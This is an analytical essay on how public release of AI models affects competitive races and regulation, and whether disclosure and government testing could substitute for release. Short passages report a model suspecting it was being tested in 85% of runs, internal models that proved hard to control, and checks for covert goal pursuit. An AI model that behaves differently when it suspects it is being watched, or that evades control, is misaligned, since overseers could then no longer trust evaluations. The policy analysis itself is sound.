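Releasing a popular AI model pushes competitors to hurry. After ChatGPT, Google lowered its standards for launching a chatbot, and after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI promised to bring some launches forward. There is less evidence that wide adoption has made AI harder to regulate, and even less that public access shifted governments' focus from safety to growth in 2025. But competitive pressure alone could be enough to defeat the governance argument for release, because passing a safety law sooner helps little if dangerous models arrive before it.

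### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had done much of the research behind ChatGPT and had shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but it was cautious about putting such models into its main products. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers, describes how that changed within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and became more willing to take risks. According to employees, the leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of new products if Google called the products experiments.

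That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on several measures before launch. Products still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness.

One employee who tested Bard, Google's chatbot, called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February 2023 an employee posted a message, seen by nearly 7,000 colleagues, asking the company not to launch Bard. In March, Gennai overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. Google opened it to the public shortly afterwards.

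Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with better guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Google's ethics review was already weak before ChatGPT, because the company had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team by early 2021 and most reviews were voluntary.

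Still, this is good evidence of race pressure. Google changed its standards within weeks of a rival's launch, and its own staff cited the rival as the reason. It is weaker evidence about severe risks, because the reported complaints about Bard concerned bad advice and false statements, not weapons or loss of control.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and did not release it. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time for safety. He called the decision "very commercially expensive".

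*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this decision as a costly signal. A costly signal is a statement or action that others have reason to believe because the sender will lose something by failing to live up to it. Anthropic gave up revenue it might never recover, which made its commitment to safety more credible than a press release would have.

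The report compares this with OpenAI's signals. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks and tests with the model, but the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had already overshadowed it. To avoid falling behind, competitors had tried to speed up or bypass their safety and ethics reviews, and Google had created a fast-track process called the "green lane". Helen Toner co-wrote this criticism while she was on OpenAI's board.

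But Anthropic's restraint did not prevent a race and may have helped start one. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which carries Reuters reporting from June 2026, gives the account of four people familiar with the events. OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later.

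If that account is right, the rumour brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. Had OpenAI released a similar product in March instead, Google would probably have declared its code red that spring, and political attention would probably have come only a few months later than it did. This limits how much the decision to launch in November can be blamed for Google's response or credited with speeding up governance.

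### DeepSeek's open release

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it. The model matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek said training cost under $6 million. Meyer (2025) points out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Even so, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17% in a day, reducing the company's value by almost $600 billion.

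OpenAI and Meta reacted quickly. Altman said he would move up some of OpenAI's releases, and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) lists two OpenAI price cuts within days and the launch of o3-mini on 31 January. The launch is weak evidence of a race, though, because OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January.

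The effect on open weights may have mattered more. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), Altman said OpenAI needed a new open-source strategy. That August the company published the weights of two language models, the first it had released openly since GPT-2. If DeepSeek's success contributed to that decision, one irreversible release encouraged another, by a company that had once explained at length why it was withholding a model.

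Public access can also help competitors directly. OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained a model on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Nobody had confirmed the claim when *Brief analysis* appeared. But distillation needs many answers from the original model, and these are much easier to collect when anyone can open an account.

Governments responded to R1 within days, mostly over data and security. Italy's privacy authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an Australian direction to government bodies about DeepSeek's products from 4 February, 15 days after the release, and a warning from the Czech cybersecurity agency that July. It argues that such measures should distinguish DeepSeek's online service from copies people run on their own computers.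 A ban on the app stops data from going to China but doesn't limit what someone could do with the downloaded model.

R1 strengthened the case for speed in Washington. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" and said American companies had to focus on competing to win. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right to drop Biden's safety rules, arguing that China had imposed nothing similar on its companies. But Meyer notes that China had recently adopted extensive rules for AI companies.

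### Would holding back slow the race?

Defenders of release reply that competitors were already building these models, so one company's restraint would achieve little. Google had LaMDA, and Anthropic had Claude. Amodei made a similar point about R1, arguing that its efficiency fitted the established trend (McKay, *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*). He supports limits on chip exports to China, so he had a reason to play down the idea that they had failed, but the general point seems right.

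However, Google did not rush a chatbot to market just because it had one in the laboratory. Its researchers had one for more than a year, and nobody lowered the score a product needed to launch. ChatGPT showed Google's leaders that hundreds of millions of people might want such a product and that a competitor could reach them first. OpenAI's business customers were already widely using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google more than any new capability did.

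Withholding a model also doesn't stop competitors from hearing about it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a case in which a laboratory publishes proof of a dangerous capability in an unreleased model while a rival decides whether to speed up. The proof makes speeding up look riskier to the rival, but it also suggests the laboratory is ahead.

Suppose speeding up is worth *a* to the rival if the laboratory is ahead and *b* if it isn't. Speeding up also uses resources worth *c* and carries an extra risk *h*, which the warning has confirmed. The rival speeds up if it puts the chance that the laboratory is ahead above (*c* + *h* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). With the invented values *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 4 and *h* = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 50%. A rival that puts the chance at 60% will speed up even if it fully believes the warning.

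Ding uses Claude Mythos Preview as the main example, but finds no public evidence that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The evidence for the effect of rumours is better. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough.

The other reply is that withholding models only leads to a larger jump in capability later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. In its model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high, while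 at intermediate risk either outcome is stable. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its competitor notices.

Release reduces this problem by making progress visible, but only for the models that companies choose to release. In the theoretical model, the benefit comes from knowing what competitors have internally. A company could keep a stronger model for its own staff while selling last year's to the public, and its competitors would still have to guess what it had.

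Some evidence also suggests that falling behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to how their opponent had just behaved. A laboratory game is very different from corporate decision-making, but Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. In February 2026, the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). It would now delay only while it believed it had a significant lead.

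On balance, the replies show that one company's restraint can't stop a race, but release may still add to it. A rumour can make a competitor hurry for two weeks, while a successful product also brings in customers and investment that pay for years of further work. The blogger thezvi calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" for spending on language models, and lists the money and attention it brought OpenAI among its main effects.

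### How many businesses depend on AI?

Objectors also argue that wide use makes AI harder to control, as the Collingridge dilemma would predict. This argument depends first on how widely AI is used, and the available figures differ a lot.

| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% to 20% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees (Census Bureau) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
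| Individuals using generative AI for work (Real-Time Population Survey) | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI | July 2026 | 56% |

The range of 17% to 20% comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, gives the employee-weighted figure, which is higher because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports the survey of individuals.

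TechInformed compares Ramp's AI adoption figure of 56% with the official Census figure of 22%. Ramp, which handles business spending, counts purchases by its own customers, who are not a random sample of American firms. The Census survey measures use, not payment. The Census figures are the better guide to how much of the economy depends on AI.

The choice affects a comparison that would otherwise support the objection. The analyst who compiled the list of AI regulatory events also calculated that adoption by American businesses rose from 5.2% to 43.8% between January 2023 and September 2025, a factor of 8.4, while the number of binding rules grew by a factor of only 2.4.

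Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that the official figures stayed between 3% and 9% over roughly the same years, but argues that they were too low. Adoption therefore at most tripled in the official series, which is close to the growth in rules. That series can't simply be extended to 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. This change probably raised the measured adoption rate immediately.

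A percentage of firms and a count of laws measure different kinds of things, so even with better data, it would mean little that one grew faster than the other. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts as one law but covers 27 countries. Growth rates also depend heavily on when the count begins, and there were very few binding AI rules in early 2023.

Spending is a better sign of dependence, and it varies widely. TechInformed reports that the median business paying for AI in Ramp's data spends $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% spends $7,401. A firm spending $12 per employee could probably cancel its subscription without much trouble. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If so, resistance to regulation will come mostly from developers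 and a few heavy users, and it will start long before the whole economy depends on AI.

The American government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a small test of how much users depend on a released model. Anthropic, quoted in Just Security, objected that officials should not recall a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the government went ahead. Users could fall back on older models, and the new one had been out for three days, so they lost little by giving it up. Only a longer suspension of a model that businesses had built on for years would show how strong that dependence is.

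Users can also come to depend on a model that isn't publicly available. A developer could sell a model only to banks, hospitals and software companies, and those customers might be more reluctant to lose it than casual users of a free chatbot. The objection therefore applies to commercial use in general, including some kinds of restricted access.

### Lobbying

Many more companies began lobbying on AI after ChatGPT's release. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups that started with more than $100 million and favours light regulation. Google and Meta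 have since launched their own group to influence elections in California, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*.

These figures are hard to interpret because lobbying increases when there are more bills. If public attention leads to more bills, lobbying will increase even if legislators also pass more rules than before. Many of the organisations are ordinary firms, universities and unions, some of which want regulation.

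Developers' positions are mixed. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. Yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI that month of working to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI answered that it was developing safeguards that governments had not yet required, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Even if Bores is right, Altman's support could be sincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still oppose a state law that would delay its own work.

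One of the 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that race dynamics directly increase lobbying for deregulation. That seems plausible, since a company loses more from a delay when a competitor is close behind. If so, the objections about competition and adoption reinforce each other.

### Do users and businesses come to want rules?

A defender can reply that widespread use of a technology creates supporters of regulation as well as opponents. Businesses sometimes want safety rules because customers won't trust the product without them. America's early aviation companies lobbied for federal regulation because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without safety standards, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926.

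*State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025) is the most direct attempt to link AI use and regulation. It compares the number of AI laws in each American state with how often residents search Google for AI tools. States with more laws tended to have more searches. The correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.45 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

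With 50 states, chance is unlikely to produce correlations this large. But the number of laws accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in searches (0.45² is roughly 0.2), and other differences between states could explain the correlation. California has a large technology industry and a full-time legislature, so it would likely have many searches and many laws even if neither affected the other. Searches for ChatGPT are also an imperfect measure of its use.

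Nonnecke works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The title suggests that laws encourage use, but the case for public release depends on use leading to laws. The data fit both ideas equally well, but they count against a simple version of the adoption objection, in which the places most enthusiastic about AI refuse to regulate it.

### From safety to growth

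The hype objection is that public releases mainly persuade governments that AI will make them rich. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, calls consumer chatbots "brilliant marketing" for the idea that much greater advances are just around the corner. A government that believes this may decide that slowing down is too risky. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that many policymakers since 2022 have embraced a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI.

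Governments' priorities changed in 2025. Britain had called its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion of investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

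ChatGPT's release pushed the European Parliament towards strict rules on large models, but it may also have contributed to France's opposition to them by helping to create a national champion for the French government to defend. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, France's leading AI developer, in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, at the height of investors' excitement about chatbots. Mistral was among the start-ups that France wanted to protect when it opposed the rules that autumn.

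The repeal of Executive Order 14110 doesn't fit the objection well. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, to cancel it on his first day in office. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump repealed the order within hours of his inauguration on 20 January 2025, along with nearly 80 of Biden's other actions, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, so R1 can't have caused the repeal, although Sacks later used R1 to justify it.

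Party politics explains most of the repeal, but AI's low priority among voters probably helped. Fortune (2024) observed during the campaign that AI had become a popular topic but not a top concern for voters. If public access had created the strong political demand for safety rules that the argument for release depends on, repealing them would have been riskier. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a new order whose stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes this aim as the administration's broad approach to AI.

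In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered too burdensome. His executive order couldn't repeal those laws, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The order's main arguments were that 50 sets of rules would burden companies and that the United States was in a race with its adversaries. Competition clearly shaped the second argument, but the order doesn't show how much of that competition came from public releases.

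The EU's retreat was narrower than it may seem. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, due in August 2026. The new dates would be as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, though European firms had also complained for years about the cost of regulation. The EU adopted a postponement in 2026.

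The postponed duties date from the 2021 draft, before ChatGPT. The duties on general-purpose models, which ChatGPT had helped to strengthen, began to apply in August 2025 as planned. If hype about chatbots had caused the postponement, the rules on chatbot makers would probably have been postponed first.

Public access is also a weak explanation for these changes because it hardly changed. People in America and Europe could use ChatGPT throughout 2023, when their governments were writing safety rules, and throughout 2025, when they were weakening or delaying some of them. The American election is a better explanation. Access may still have contributed slowly, through the investment and national pride that built up around AI companies, but nobody has separated that effect from the effect of competition with China. That competition was driving American chip policy before ChatGPT.

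### Faster rules and less time

An example with invented numbers shows how race pressure could make a country worse off even though it legislates sooner. All dates are in months from today.

| | Without public release | With public release |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules take effect | Month 60 | Month 48 |
| Dangerous capability arrives | Month 72 | Month 54 |
| Time between the two | 12 months | 6 months |

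Release brings the rules forward by a year but the danger forward by 18 months, so regulators have half as long to hire inspectors, test models and fix mistakes in the law before they need it. Someone who looked only at the date of the law would miss this and count the release as a success.

Release lengthens this margin only if it brings the rules forward by more months than it brings the danger forward. In this example, the rules would have to arrive by month 42 to keep the original 12 months. But if release brought the danger forward by only four months, to month 68, the margin would grow to 20 months and the case for release would look very strong.

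Nobody has measured how far public release brings dangerous capabilities forward. Reuters' account suggests that the rumours about Claude moved ChatGPT's launch by a few months, but this concerns when a product was released rather than when a capability was developed. Britain's AI Security Institute has found models' hacking skills improving faster than it first estimated, which could reflect competition, better methods or more computing power. Developers may also learn enough from public use to make later models safer, in which case release would delay the danger even while speeding up capabilities.

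The effect of release on the rules is only slightly better known. For the AI Act, it seems to have been small in either direction. It was probably larger for Biden's reporting duty, but that lasted about a year, and a rule that is no longer in force when the danger arrives adds no time to prepare. No one has worked out how much a month of preparation helps, which must depend on whether the regulator has the staff and legal powers to use it.

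Researchers could at least narrow the range for capabilities. They could estimate how much of developers' spending since 2022 came from customers and investors that ChatGPT attracted, and then how much later each frontier model would have finished training without that money. Most of the necessary figures are private, although Anthropic and OpenAI will have to publish more of them as they go public.

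## Could disclosure and government testing replace public release?

Disclosure and government testing could probably replace public release for severe risks. A government can learn what a model can do before the public has it, as long as competent people test the model and report the results honestly. But in 2026 most arrangements for this depended on a developer's goodwill or another government's permission. Public release lets outsiders test the model without asking anyone.

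Public release also gives politicians a reason to act, because voters and journalists can see the technology for themselves. Disclosure and testing that informed only a few officials would not create this pressure.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a way for developers to let people use an AI system without handing it over. The developer limits what users can do with the system and prevents them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. This works best when the model runs on the developer's own servers and users send it requests. The developer can then refuse a request or close an account.

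ChatGPT is a form of structured access, since its users never receive the model's weights. Shevlane contrasted structured access with distributing software openly, so the idea does not by itself favour a small group of users over the public. To replace public release, a developer would have to offer the same kind of interface only to researchers, with permissions that suit their work. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might need a version that answers dangerous questions, which nobody would want to sell to the public.

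In 2019, OpenAI similarly shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with partner institutions. The weakness is that the developer chooses the researchers and can drop any who publish unwelcome results. An independent body could choose them instead, but only if the developer agreed or the law required it. Shevlane thought the institutions around structured access had a lot of room to develop.

### Testing by government institutes

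Government testers get a model before its launch, give it tasks such as breaking into a simulated network, and compare its results with those of earlier models. They report their findings to the developer, who decides whether to release the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has done this for several years, and its published test of Mythos Preview showed how quickly the institute can inform other governments.

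But the institute, one of the world's most experienced testing teams, could lose its access under American rules it might not be allowed to read. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The White House wanted an American review first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, it was still unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out.

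By late November the institute had evaluated at least one new model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work, which makes good results less reassuring. This is mainly a problem for tests of how a model behaves rather than what it can do, since a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown it has the skill, even if it suspected a test.

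One argument for public release is that real use could show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But a developer's own staff also use models for real work, so an inspector with access to the records of that work could learn much the same thing before release.

### Duties to disclose

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump administration, proposed disclosure rules in TIME. They wanted developers to tell the public when a model in development first shows a major new capability, and to publish the goals they train models to follow and their arguments for why the models are safe. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection. Kokotajlo and Ball had taken opposite sides over California's SB 1047, so their agreement suggests that transparency can appeal to people who disagree about regulation.

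If developers had to report new capabilities, governments could learn of them sooner than they do through public release. Governments would hear about a capability when the developer's staff first observed it, which may be months before customers can use it.

That delay could grow. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two reasons why developers may release less. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to a company when used internally than when sold, and keeping it internal also prevents competitors from using it. The report notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. So ChatGPT, the best-known example of iterative deployment, did not show governments the frontier when it was released in November 2022, because OpenAI's staff already had a much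 more capable model.

Models used internally can also be riskier than public versions. Developers often experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests that a public version would refuse. An internal model might have permission to change the company's code, including the code used to train its successor. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public knows little about what permissions these models have.

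Apollo proposes targeted transparency. Before using a highly advanced model internally, a company would share its capabilities, test results and safety measures with selected staff and relevant government agencies. The company would also set rules for who may use the model, check whether the model is covertly pursuing its own goals, and prepare emergency plans with the government. In return, the company might get help with security or energy supplies. Unlike Kokotajlo and Ball, Apollo would not necessarily inform the public. Limiting disclosure keeps trade secrets and dangerous details confidential, but it leaves voters and most legislators unaware of a problem unless officials choose to tell them.

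The recommendations are for companies to adopt voluntarily, although existing law might already reach further than it seems to. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to include internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) is less optimistic. It identifies three gaps in the rules for frontier models:

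- It is often unclear whether a law covers internal systems at all.
- Compliance criteria are static, while a developer can keep changing a model that it uses internally.
- Regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

The gaps come from treating AI like an ordinary product, whose risks begin when it reaches the market. In California, SB 53 partly fills the third gap by requiring summaries of internal risks, but the state still relies on what developers report. Toh (2026) likewise argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky private uses as well as public releases.

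### Amodei's case for compulsory testing

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for outside testing of frontier models. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company concentrated on transparency laws because it was still unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. He argues that a detailed safety law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, whereas disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write better-targeted rules.

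Disclosure and government testing are another way to solve the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used. OpenAI wants society to learn what needs regulating by using the models, whereas Amodei wanted it to learn from developers' tests and incident reports. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also sells its models to the public, so it has never relied on disclosure alone.

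By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a set amount of computing power for the four severe risks he had named. The tester could be a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

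Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The concern is reasonable, since a large company can pay for testing more easily than a small one. Applying the rules only above a high computing threshold would exempt most small developers but still burden a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

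A more serious problem with the aircraft comparison is that an AI model that fails its test may already be writing code and running experiments inside the company that built it, whereas an airliner that fails certification carries no passengers. If the government can only block release, the company can keep using the model internally. Amodei's list of risks includes automated AI research, which is mainly a danger of internal use, so the government's power would need to cover internal use too.

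### What public access adds

Public access provides far more testers than any institute could hire. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of a million. A team that ran 10,000 typical conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, while 100 million public conversations would produce it about 100 times. These numbers are invented, and the comparison understates what professional testers can find, because they search for failures on purpose. But it shows why they can miss rare problems that appear only in ordinary use.

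Someone still has to notice the 100 failures. Users may not recognise a dangerous answer, and only the developer can search all the conversations. The developer therefore gets much of the advantage of having many testers, unless the law requires it to report what it finds.

Public access also makes evidence harder to suppress. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne says that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There may have been good security reasons, but outsiders can't check the redacted parts. With a public model, a sceptical scientist can repeat a test and publish the result whatever the company or a ministry would prefer. A foreign institute that was refused early access can also test the model after launch.

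Another argument for public access is that it spreads power more widely. Altman wrote in April 2026 that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. If only developers and security agencies have the strongest models, the public has to trust them both to assess the danger and to use the models well. A disclosure law does not solve this, because it can tell people about a capability without letting them use it.

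### What testers can learn without release

Testers can often learn more than the public about severe risks. They can examine a helpful-only version to see what the model can do, while the public version refuses many of the most informative requests. Millions of users may find ways around the public version's safeguards, but a developer can pay specialists to look for them before launch.

Partner companies can also find problems, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Just Security cites.

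Release can also cause irreversible harm. Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off in an evening because the model ran on its servers. If someone had already used it to steal medical records, switching it off would not have recovered the records. With open weights, the developer cannot even recall the model. If users are the first to reveal a severe risk, the harm may already have happened by then. A test on a simulated network gives an earlier warning at little risk to the public.

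The case for public release is stronger for harms that short tests can miss, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A model could still be released after passing tests for severe risks, so governments can learn about some harms from testing and others from public use.

### When the strongest models stay inside

By November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be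 fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

The sources were anonymous and the report doesn't say how many employees share these views, so "many" could mean a large minority or much less. But in the replies as Axios reported them, neither company denied the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

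Anthropic's warning matters because these models are already in use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. According to Faisal, Anthropic has also reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The public learned of both without access to the models. The 26% figure is weaker evidence than an inspection because it comes from the company itself, but public use of the models could not have revealed it.

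If companies keep their strongest models internal, they can continue iterative deployment only with weaker ones. The public would adapt to the weaker models while the companies moved further ahead, and a later release could bring the sudden jump that iterative deployment was meant to avoid. Some insiders favor keeping the best models internal and selling products based on them for science, mathematics and business. This would spread some of the benefits, but outsiders would see only selected results.

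In his April essay, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, and he can imagine giving up some of users' freedom for more resilience. During such a period, a developer could still proceed in small steps, with testers and officials examining each model before the company relied on it internally. This would preserve the gradual learning that OpenAI values, but governments would learn about models through testing instead of public release.

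The Axios report also shows that information alone can create political pressure. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that within a day or so, Senator Mark Kelly demanded safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Neither needed access to the models. However, both were already familiar with AI, and all four senators quoted caucus with the Democrats, who are in opposition to Trump. Their statements show that the issue has their attention, but they aren't evidence that a law is coming.

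### Was Burnham responding to these reports?

On 30 November, six days after the Axios report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international limits on AI while answering questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham credits a letter from the AI Security Institute and recent conversations with developers. Neither his quoted answers nor the official account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), mentions the Axios report.

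In a letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It warned, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November.

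Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, so the Axios report did not start the policy. The report may have affected the timing or tone of the calls, which came four days later, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Burnham's statement is better evidence that testing and private briefings influenced him, because he named those as his reasons. Public experience of AI also played some part. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

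He proposed four principles:

1. People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, perhaps while working inside the companies.
4. AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The second and third are close to Kokotajlo and Ball's disclosure rules and Amodei's outside testing. None requires public release. But they bind nobody yet, and Burnham hopes to agree them as a "Manchester Compact" at a G20 summit in November 2027. The agreement would cover most leading developers only if the United States joined. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain's Cyber Security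 and Resilience Bill is nearer to becoming law, but it mainly places duties on the essential services, data centres and IT providers that attackers might target.

### Do regulators have the capacity?

Regulators also need people who can understand the information and act on it. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, only 24% of 130 central banks and financial authorities collected data on how the firms they supervise were adopting AI. Another 43% had no plans to start within two years. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors.

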